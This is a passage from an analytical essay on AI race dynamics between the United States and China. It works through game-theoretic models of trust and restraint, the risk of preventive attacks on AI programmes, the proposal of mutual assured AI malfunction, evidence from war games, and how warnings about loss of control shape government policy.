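The analysis could have reached the trust dilemma sooner. It includes the dangers only where both sides race, but a misaligned AI would also harm a country that raced alone. Lowering the payoff for racing alone to reflect this would make restraint more attractive without assuming anything about how well cooperation would work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the outcomes matters and that readers should not put much weight on the particular numbers. The final numbers would give a threshold of one third, but other numbers in the same order could give almost any threshold.

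Their most useful addition is the argument that a state's own choice affects the chance that its rival will hold back. The calculations above treat that chance as fixed. A state that races gives its rival a reason to fear losing and persuades it that mutual restraint is impossible, whereas a state that holds back can still use diplomacy or threats to stop its rival from racing. A government that says a race is inevitable may therefore help to cause one.

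### Why fear of losing still matters

Opponents of restraint reply that ASI differs from nuclear weapons. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reproduces Hunter Ash's argument that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building ASI and using it would be the same act. A country that held back while its rival secretly built a well-controlled ASI would have no way to retaliate. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom well above 50%.

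*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a small model in its reply. If neither side builds ASI, both get 0. If one side builds it, that side loses control of it with probability q, and everyone loses D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses W. If both sides try to build it, each has an even chance of building it first.

Racing alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, where q is the chance of doom, W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom. The game becomes a trust dilemma when this is less than zero, which happens when q is greater than W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. It is 50% or higher only if doom is no worse than winning is good. The harm from losing the race is not in the formula, so fear of losing cannot turn a trust dilemma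 into a prisoner's dilemma.

Fear of losing does, however, change how much trust a state needs. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 10% chance of happening, a state would have to be completely certain that its rival will hold back. If the chance of doom is 20%, the necessary trust falls to 44%. It rises again to 71% if losing to the rival is also five times as bad as winning is good, because being cheated would be much worse. Ash is therefore wrong about which game this is, if the model is roughly right, but correct that a state with a lot to lose will find it harder to hold back.

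### When a state would hold back

Roussel and colleagues, whose finding about uncertainty the previous section described, also let the stakes and the balance of power vary. Four variables determine whether each of their two states races or pauses:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the lead of the state that is ahead. It is 0 when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing to a safe winner is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
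- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, C, is how bad loss of control would be for both states, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure the states are about whether anyone can build ASI and what it would take. When σ is small, even a modest lead almost guarantees victory.

A state that pauses takes no risk of losing control if it wins, but it is less likely to beat a rival that races. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of catastrophe, so its safety level s is 0.85. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Respondents typically put the chance of human extinction at around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of them gave comparably severe outcomes at least a 10% chance. The 15% figure is a judgement, because the surveys asked about advanced AI in general, not how much danger racing would add.

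The appendix to the paper gives the conditions for pausing. Let L be a state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much speed a state gains by racing. A state prefers to pause if its rival pauses when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1.

It prefers to pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

For the state that is ahead, L = 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)). For the one behind, it is 1 minus that.

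Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. Then L is 0.5, B is 1.5, and the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. These thresholds separate three of what Roussel and colleagues call "worlds". In Preemption, where C is below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. In Trust, where C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, where C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

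The upper threshold is so high because a state that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, since the racing rival then usually wins.

The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. The leader is far enough ahead to pause, but the state behind races because it sees its only chance of winning. With a lead of 0.3 in this example, that happens whenever C is below about 3.9. The leader's restraint would then fail however much the other state trusted it, because that state would be sure of the leader's intentions and take advantage of them.

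The same payoffs show how much trust two equal states would need within the world of Trust.

| Cost of uncontrolled ASI (C) | Chance of the rival pausing that a state needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 8 | 3% |

Two governments that agree they are in a trust dilemma could therefore need very different amounts of reassurance. If both think that losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good, they can pause despite strong doubts about each other. A government that thinks losing control would be only twice as bad has to be nearly 80% sure that the other will pause too.

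A moderate lead of 0.1 makes the world of Trust much smaller, covering only values of C from about 2.8 to 4.3. The state behind has more to gain by racing and so needs a stronger reason to pause, while the leader is more willing to pause on its own. A smaller prize lowers both thresholds. If the states are level and W is 0.7, they can agree to pause once C reaches 0.8, and each would pause alone at 5.9.

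Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium now, but that more people are coming to see loss of control as very damaging, which would create more room for one. A later section covers whether warnings about loss of control also make victory look more valuable.

The "moratorium" in the model slows the contest and removes the risk but doesn't stop it, so when both states pause, one of them still eventually wins. If the winner takes everything, two equal states that pause each face a 50% chance of total defeat. A permanent ban on ASI would remove both that danger and the chance of victory, so a government might accept a ban but reject the model's pause, or the reverse.

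### RAND's version

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a simpler model for RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries each develop AGI at a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

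A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma. The title of their paper mentions only the prisoner's dilemma, but their results allow either game.

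If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and x is 0.2, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. With a shared cost of 1, both countries accelerate whatever they believe about each other. With a shared cost of 4, they can cooperate if each thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the other will. The trust needed in this model is the gain divided by the shared cost, so Katzke and Futerman's 11% would require a shared cost of about 22.

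In RAND's model, by Abraham and colleagues, a country would never hold back alone. Both countries bear the whole of c as soon as either accelerates, so a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival races runs the same risk and is less likely to win. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a country can make disaster slightly less likely by competing cautiously, and it will do so if disaster would be bad enough. This assumption about danger seems closer to how loss of control would happen, while RAND's fits war better because one country's crash programme could be enough to start a war.

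Abraham and colleagues also consider a repeated game in which two countries choose a pace each round while AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in that round. Until it arrives, both earn returns from ordinary AI. Repetition usually makes cooperation easier because players can punish cheating later. It helps less here because the game ends when AGI arrives, so a country that cheats and wins escapes punishment.

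The interim returns can still make cooperation stable if careful development earns more than accelerating does before AGI arrives. In the example above with a shared cost of 1, accelerating has a net advantage of 1.4. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and each country keeps the pace it chose at the start, careful development has to earn about 0.16 more per round to offset this. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 1.4 more. Agreements are therefore easier to keep while AGI seems far away. But careful development may not earn more, because a company with the most capable model can usually charge the most for it. The interim returns would then be another reason to accelerate.

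RAND has since published more games in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). These add risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and Root finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### Buying trust with costly signals

All these thresholds assume that a government's trust in its rival is fixed. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) asks how one state can increase another's trust. Announcing peaceful intentions isn't enough, because an aggressor would lose nothing by announcing them too. A state can instead send a costly signal, which is a concession that an untrustworthy state would not be willing to make. Kydd's main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states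 are.

In an example with the payoffs from the start of this section, honest states have the trust-dilemma payoffs and opportunists have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Each side thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other is honest. That is below the 11% threshold, so even two honest states would not cooperate if they had to do it all at once.

Suppose the two states divide the agreement into two steps and put 60% of the stakes in the first. If either side cheats in the first step, both race in the second. An honest state expects 1.36 from cooperating in the first step and 1.06 from racing. An opportunist expects 1.40 from cooperating in the first step and cheating in the second, but 1.60 from racing at once. Only honest states cooperate in the first step, so if both do, they can complete the agreement with confidence.

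With these payoffs, the first step has to cover between 50% and 90% of the stakes. If it covers only 10%, an opportunist will cooperate to win its rival's confidence and then cheat on the other 90%, so its cooperation doesn't show that it can be trusted. Even an honest state will not risk a first step that covers more than 90%.

Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies the model to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempt to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. For a signal to reassure, the other side also has to be willing to learn from it. John Foster Dulles attributed Soviet concessions to weakness, so he would have learned nothing from the first step in the example.

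International relations scholars disagree about how often states can send costly signals of peaceful intent. Offensive realists think states have to assume the worst about each other, so even two peaceful states will compete. Others think a rational, peaceful state can always find a signal that is costly enough to be credible but not too dangerous to send. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This is evidence that people can use and understand costly signals, but it is weaker evidence that governments would send them, because the participants' countries were not at risk.

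A state might send a signal of the right size by halting its largest AI training run for long enough that its rival could catch up. But the state has to be able to survive this first step if the rival cheats, and Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that it may not. He expects that once AI systems can speed up AI research, a state that falls a few months behind could stay behind for good. If he is right, the state would risk almost everything on the first step, and any concession large enough to convince the rival would be too dangerous to make. Such signals are therefore more useful early, while a state could still recover from a broken promise.

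### Payoffs that nobody has measured

Every result above follows from payoffs that the modeller chose. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for example, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Slowing down for safety always lowers this number, whatever the rival does, so every country races. The formula leaves out AI disasters, so a country that followed it would have no reason to fear one. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control lies in the future. This assumes that governments think the same way, which they may well do.

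Katzke and Futerman also assume their conclusion to some extent when they give a lone racer 2 out of 10. They argue for a low number but cannot show that it is 2 rather than 9, and the necessary trust is 11% if it is 2 and 50% if it is 9. Nobody has measured these payoffs, and it is hard to see how anybody could, because they depend on how a handful of leaders would compare national defeat with the loss of human control. Most of those leaders have probably never had to make that comparison.

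Leaders in the two countries might also weigh the risks and benefits differently. If Washington sees a prisoner's dilemma and Beijing sees a trust dilemma, Washington will race, and Beijing will race because it expects Washington to. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and benefits alike, and Roussel and colleagues assume that C is the same for both. Both groups list relaxing these assumptions as future work.

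A state's leaders may have different payoffs from the state itself. Roussel and colleagues mention that elections every four years can make a quick success worth more to an American president than to the country. A reader of the LessWrong post suggested that an ageing leader who expected ASI to cure ageing might be unwilling to wait for it.

The games also offer little evidence about joint development, because cooperating in most of them means not racing. The model in *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) comes closer, because its developers share knowledge and cooperation becomes more valuable as more of them join. Young imagines a consortium whose full members would share their AI models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. Young's model assumes that audits catch 80% of the cheats they examine. But Young's proof that cooperation can last uses a theorem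 for games in which everyone sees every move, so it does not establish that such audits would be enough.

Such sharing could make cooperation more rewarding but also require more trust. Suppose that working together raises the payoff for mutual cooperation in the original game from 10 to 14. A partner that left with everyone's weights would be much better off than a state that had raced alone, so the payoff for cheating might rise from 2 to 12. The trust needed would then rise from 11% to 33%, even though both sides would gain more from the project than from simply holding back.

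In these models, a government that does not trust its rival enough to hold back always races. A real government might instead use force to stop its rival, an option none of the models includes.

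## How fear of a rival's programme could lead to an attack

A government that thinks it is losing a race to ASI can attack its rival's programme instead of speeding up its own. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, counts both hacking and military force as preventive attack. The targets could be chip plants, data centres, power lines, the AI models themselves or the people who build them. The methods range from missile strikes to sabotage so subtle that its victims blame a software fault.

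States have already attacked rivals' nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian centrifuges. Neither Iraq nor Iran could respond with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both could, so either would need a much stronger motive to attack the other.

### From fear to attack

Attacking a nuclear-armed country makes sense only to a government that fears something nearly as bad as nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival's ASI could be that bad, because it might take away the government's ability to retaliate against a nuclear strike. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prioritize weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither would gain by striking first. Chinese strategists write of an "asymmetric strategic stability" that also depends on both sides staying vulnerable,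 and ASI could end that vulnerability for one side.

American supporters of a race have given Beijing reason to expect this. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

An American promise to leave China alone would not remove the fear. Once the United States no longer had to worry about retaliation, nothing would hold it to the promise, and a later president might not want to keep it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can cause a war even when both governments understand each other's present intentions, so better information about those intentions doesn't solve it.

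A state that fears a rival's programme is under pressure to attack early, because an attack that would work this year may be impossible once the rival has ASI. Mueller compares this to Japan's position in 1941, when desperation led it into a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in the race.

Chinese leaders would also have to believe they could keep the fighting limited. Katzke and Futerman concede that an all-out nuclear war would threaten China as much as American ASI would. But Chinese leaders might expect the United States to absorb a cyberattack or a few conventional strikes without using nuclear weapons. Having a non-nuclear option could therefore make an attack more likely.

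An example with invented numbers shows how these beliefs combine. Suppose Chinese leaders rate American domination as a loss of 100 and nuclear war as a loss of 200. If they wait, their expected loss is 100 times the chance that the United States will dominate them. If they attack, they risk nuclear war, and if the attack fails without starting one, they still face the risk of American domination. The last column shows how likely domination has to seem before attacking looks better than waiting.

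| Chance that an attack stops the programme | Chance that it leads to nuclear war | Chance of domination that makes attacking look better |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 16% |
| 20% | 5% | 42% |
| 60% | 20% | 59% |
| 20% | 20% | No chance is high enough |

In the first row, the leaders would still attack even if reassurance lowered their estimate of the danger from 50% to 30%. In the last row, they would not attack even if they were certain of being dominated.

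Leaders could also misjudge the risk of escalation. The victim of a cyberattack on a data centre can't be sure that the attacker will stop there. Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. AI would also leave less time for decisions, and a government that was losing ground might hand some nuclear launch decisions to machines. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, known as the "dead hand".

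### The choice between spying and force

China could also try to steal what it can't build in time. Katzke and Futerman think this creates a dilemma for an American ASI project. If Chinese espionage works, China keeps pace by copying research that the United States paid for. If it fails, China can't keep pace, which gives it a reason to use force.

Better security would not clearly help. Isolating the computers from outside networks and keeping staff under close surveillance could drive away the best researchers. These measures would also probably concentrate the work in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage. Secrets might still leak, since even the Manhattan Project failed to keep important information from the Soviet Union.

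Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. The first is that its rivals have not grasped what ASI would mean, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The second is that it hides its progress, which would be hard because rivals can watch its energy use, supply chains and what its researchers do. The third is that China thinks its own chances of winning are good enough that it need not risk an attack. In that case the race would be very close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that is supposed to give it time to work on safety.

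This argument works against people who want to race because they expect ASI to be decisive. It is weaker against anyone who doubts this, since China might also decide not to attack because it thought it could survive coming second.

The dilemma may also be too simple, because a state that steals its rival's models might still attack. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects other states to stay close behind the United States by stealing its models, but thinks a shortage of computing power will limit how much they can do with them. China could then have a copy of the best American system, run far fewer instances of it, and still fear defeat. In that case, the theft would not have made the United States safer from attack.

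Mueller describes a calmer possibility, in which Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans build AGI first because they expect to copy it and put it to better use. A preventive attack on the American programme would then be counterproductive, and spying on it would be a priority. On this account, successful spying helps to keep the peace, so very tight American security could endanger it.

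### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of attack could prevent a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state would sabotage any rival project that was about to win a monopoly on power, and that if every state expects this, none will try for a monopoly. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. In the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they predicted that MAIM would become "the default regime" as governments recognised the danger.

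Sabotage could begin with covert interference in training runs and escalate to destroying data centres. The threat of sabotage works only while AI projects remain vulnerable, so states that want to preserve it might agree to concentrate their computing power where others can see and reach it.

MAIM is relevant to the case for cooperation because it requires little trust. Two governments that assume the worst about their rival can still deter each other if each can see what the other is building and knows which steps would provoke an attack.

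Critics doubt that governments could meet those requirements. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points and find it weaker or less certain on all of them. A nuclear launch is an unmistakable signal to retaliate, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Radar and satellites can detect incoming missiles, but a state might hide a data centre underground or spread its training over many sites. Even if rivals could see the whole project, they might not be able to tell how dangerous its AI was. An attack might also achieve little, because the owner could rebuild or move the work elsewhere.

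Their point about attribution is less convincing. MAIM mainly requires a state to know who is building ASI, so it matters less that, as they rightly say, nobody may know who is behind an attack by AI systems. The difficulty of tracing attacks affects the saboteur instead. Mueller notes that a state which expects its sabotage to stay secret is hard to deter with threats of retaliation. Secrecy therefore makes sabotage more tempting, but the saboteur also finds it harder to show that it has carried out a threat.

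Wildeford and Delaney's best objection is that the victim can deter sabotage too. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if Washington expected them to, it could ignore their threats. In the example above, this would move China from the first row towards the third.

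The threat of retaliation in kind would be less likely to deter a state that is losing the race. Mueller, drawing on a 2025 commentary he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, says that such a state might gladly lose its best data centres in exchange for destroying the leader's, because the leader would lose more. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse, and its rival might doubt that it would follow through.

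A reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently by one of the proposal's authors, offers a clearer red line: thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The writer expects such a project to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. Governments could refine the line through official and unofficial talks. But companies may automate their research gradually, which makes it hard to say when one would cross the line. Rendall and colleagues write that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering.

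AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the related criticism that states would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably. A state that overestimates its rival may attack for no reason, while one that underestimates it may wait too long. MAIM therefore needs much of the same openness as a negotiated agreement. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes dropping the threats of preventive war and relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

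### Evidence from arms races and war games

There has never been a race to ASI, so the evidence comes from other kinds of arms race and from simulations. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2005 study by Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison of conventional arms races between rivals to support the claim that arms races can cause conflict. They suggest that a state that can't keep up may try to disrupt its rival's build-up instead.

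This historical evidence is hard to interpret because states that expect a war also buy weapons, so an arms race may come before a war without causing it. Comparing only rival states helps, since they are all hostile to some degree, but two rivals may still arm fastest when they already expect to fight. Conventional forces are also easier to count than AI capabilities, so past arms races may understate the danger of miscalculation in an AI race.

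The most detailed simulations come from a role-playing game called *Intelligence Rising*. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, which represent the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn represents two years. Teams choose policies and divide their research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. The games end around the arrival of "radically transformative AI", which roughly corresponds to AGI.

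In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader's programme from succeeding. A typical attack was a joint cyber operation by China and the Chinese company Tencent against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Some games ended in military conflict, and a few in the use of nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman write that the runner-up in these games regularly started a direct military conflict. That is a little stronger than the original account, which doesn't give the number of attacks and counts cyberattacks as attacks.

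Spying could also destabilise the games instead of calming them, because stolen AI models or research secrets sometimes let the laggard catch up at the last moment. Such theft was among the most common events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that, without a large international project to build the technology safely, it is one of the most likely triggers for a war late in an AI race. Building up cyber power also seemed more destabilising than building up conventional forces, perhaps because players could hide it.

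Only a few games produced a treaty to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator would ask each party in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one party with significant research resources was not. Cheating was harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Several years of trust-building followed by a treaty with rigorous inspections offered the best chance of a good outcome, but even then the result usually depended on a dice roll.

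The facilitators came to think that a guarantee of other states' autonomy was critical when one system was likely to dominate. Without it, the state that was behind could see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence, however safe the system was. Strong safety work was sometimes wasted because that state started a conflict to avoid living under its rival's values.

These findings are more useful for identifying possibilities than for estimating how likely war is. The three facilitators designed the game, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote up their own impressions, with a colleague leading the discussion. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players worked on AI or were training to do so, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is common. Most of the in-person games took place in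 Britain or the United States. The players who represented China were mostly American or European, so their attacks show what such people expect Beijing to do. The rules also made the contest implicitly zero-sum and set victory conditions, which probably encouraged players to attack near the end, when they had nothing to lose.

### Reasons to doubt that an attack would come

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND study, is more reassuring. It identifies variables that affect the pressure for preventive war, applies them to three scenarios, and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. This conclusion is based on political reasoning, not a statistical estimate.

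They also think a state would be more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. In most of the scenarios above the laggard attacks, but a leader might have better reasons to attack, because it would already know what AGI could do and might have better weapons as a result. The nuclear precedent is mixed. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949, but its early arsenal was too small to have disarmed the Soviet army.

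If Burdette and Demelash are right, reassuring the state that is behind in the race addresses the smaller danger. An agreement would also have to restrain the winner afterwards, when the winner would need it least.

James Fearon thinks that nuclear deterrence removes much of the motive for a preventive war. North Korea has a tiny fraction of American wealth and far fewer weapons, yet its nuclear arsenal makes it very hard to invade. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, in which size and strength largely decided who won. Now it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can win if it cares more about the issue. Even huge economic growth from AGI would not let the United States safely conquer China.

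Fearon doesn't think this makes war impossible. AI might improve a first strike enough to worry the other side, but not enough to make it reliable. A leader would probably still not launch one outside a crisis, because few gains would be worth the risk. The greater danger is that in a severe crisis, each government would fear that the other was about to strike. A state that no longer trusted its missiles might also respond by smuggling small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory, which would preserve deterrence but be unlikely to make either side feel safe.

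Another reason for optimism, according to Sarah Kreps, is that AGI could forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. If both governments used similar simulations, they might be less likely to misread each other in a crisis. She acknowledges that governments might trust such forecasts too much, and that shared systems could spread the same mistaken assumptions.

Kreps recommends faster development, which would leave less time for misunderstandings but could provoke an attack by making the change in power more abrupt. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage, in the same collection, expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage's forecast is closer to the truth, the uncertain period before AGI will be short anyway, and governments will have little time to prepare.

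### What cooperation could change

Inspections could correct a false belief that a rival is about to win. They could also confirm a true one, so they have to be combined with something that makes that finding less threatening. Slower development would help, because a government that expects to have later chances to act doesn't have to attack now.

A believable guarantee of autonomy would affect the motive more directly. If it reduced the harm of American dominance from 100 to 30 in the earlier example, the chance of dominance at which Chinese leaders would attack, given a good chance of a successful and limited attack, would rise from 16% to 54%. But the commitment problem also applies to the guarantee. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the two sides might have to build safeguards into the AI systems themselves and watch each other's development closely enough to confirm that the safeguards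 work. This would require unprecedented access to the most sensitive national security work.

Shared control of one project could make the guarantee more credible, because neither government would hold the technology alone. But each member could still suspect the other of running a second programme at home, and a nuclear power outside the project could still fear its members.

Some measures that reassure a rival also make an attack easier. Mueller points out that a state can't make its data centres as safe as possible while leaving them vulnerable as a sign of good faith, and that sharing technology may reduce hostility but also give the other side better means to attack. Backup facilities and a better ability to trace cyberattacks avoid this trade-off. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend building this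 kind of resilience whatever course the race takes. A state can do much of this without its rival's consent.

Cooperation on AI would do much less to ease disputes that have other causes, and Taiwan is the most dangerous of these. Mueller notes that in a war over the island, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions, even if neither had worried about AI beforehand. Fearon adds that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an invasion.

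Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced chips, so AI is a factor in the dispute. In around a third of the more recent games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized the factories of the chipmaker TSMC. The loss of chips slowed AI development but did not stop it. An agreement that gave China reliable access to advanced chips might weaken this motive, but Beijing's claim to the island is much older than AI and would remain.

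## Whether taking the danger seriously breeds paranoia or restraint

If Katzke and Futerman are right that a race for a decisive military advantage defeats its own purpose, a government should become more eager to cooperate as it takes ASI more seriously. Critics of joint development expect such a government to become more secretive and suspicious instead.

### How fear could defeat cooperation

Suppose American leaders become convinced that ASI will determine whether their country survives as an independent power. They classify the research because a single leak could be fatal, so China has to guess what they are doing. If China offers to share safety research, they suspect it wants to learn how American models work, and if it offers to pause, they suspect it needs time to catch up. They can't accept an offer to find out whether they are right, because a mistake might be permanent.

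Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* recommends much of this. According to Dubach's summary in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the essay series calls for AI laboratories to be as secure as the B-21 bomber programme and for nuclear threats to deter strikes on American data centres. Aschenbrenner expects the government to absorb the leading laboratories into a national project by 2027 or 2028. Such a project seems unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors, and even less likely to work jointly with Chinese researchers.

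High stakes can affect a government much as paranoia would, without making it paranoid. A government with more to lose needs more trust before it holds back. Its rival also has more reason to hide any cheating well, which makes a clean inspection weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose the government is 50% sure that its rival is honest and needs to be 71% sure, as in one of the earlier examples. If inspectors would catch 80% of cheats, one clean inspection is enough. If they would catch only 20%, one clean inspection raises its confidence to just 56%. It would need about four in a row, assuming each has an independent chance of catching a cheat.

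This caution could turn into paranoia, because officials who have spent years hiding their own programme may easily assume that no inspector could catch a competent cheat.

The Biden administration's policy is some evidence for the critics' view. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in 2026, the belief spread among American officials after the release of ChatGPT that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. These officials concluded that the United States had to stop China from getting there first, mainly by denying it chips. Several senior officials in the second Trump administration doubted that AGI was near, and some were more willing to sell chips to China. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for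 China to build its own chips.

The officials who took AGI more seriously were therefore tougher on China. But chip companies also lobbied for exports, and the first broad controls came a month before ChatGPT. The Biden administration also talked to China. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) recounts that American and Chinese representatives shared a stage at the AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed two weeks later to open a channel on AI. Concern about advanced AI was compatible with both export controls and diplomacy.

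### Two beliefs in one warning

Warnings about ASI usually claim both that the winner of a race could dominate everyone else and that nobody may be able to control what the winner builds. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the claim about dominance raises W, the winner's advantage, which favours racing, while the claim about control raises C, the cost of uncontrolled ASI, which favours a pause.

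The table below applies their formulas to two equally matched states, with the same technological uncertainty as in the earlier example. The values of W and C are invented.

| What a government takes from the warning | W | C | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (its views beforehand) | 0.4 | 0.2 | Pauses if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will |
| The winner will dominate | 1 | 0.2 | Races whatever its rival does |
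| Both claims, but mostly dominance | 1 | 1 | Races whatever its rival does |
| Both claims, but mostly loss of control | 1 | 3 | Pauses if it is at least 48% sure that its rival will |
| Nobody may be able to control ASI | 0.4 | 3 | Pauses whatever its rival does |

A government can therefore become five times as worried about losing control, with C rising from 0.2 to 1, and still become unwilling to cooperate because it also concluded from the same warning that the prize was enormous. In this example, each 0.1 increase in W raises the C needed to make a joint pause possible by about 0.26.

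C also depends on how leaders compare catastrophe with defeat. When W is 1, a safe victory is worth 1 in the model, defeat 0 and catastrophe −C. A leader who thinks catastrophe and defeat are equally bad has a C of 0, and one who would rather die than lose has a C below 0. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, worry about such leaders. Rendall and colleagues quote them recalling the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Better evidence about the risk might not change these officials' minds, because they could believe it and still prefer the gamble.

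The same warning about AI can lead to opposite policies. Aschenbrenner writes that reliably controlling AI much smarter than people is an unsolved problem and that failure could be catastrophic. He treats the danger as a reason to get ahead, because a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to work on safety. Brakel starts from the same premises but recommends cooperation with China. Brakel argues that there may be no race to win if ASI might kill everyone, including all Americans, and that if ASI can be controlled, China and Russia would probably attack before they let the United States become permanently dominant.

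Brakel's argument seems stronger to me on the danger of attack, which Aschenbrenner largely assumes away. Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on a government choosing to spend its lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has promised AI dominance and shown little concern about whether ASI would do what people want.

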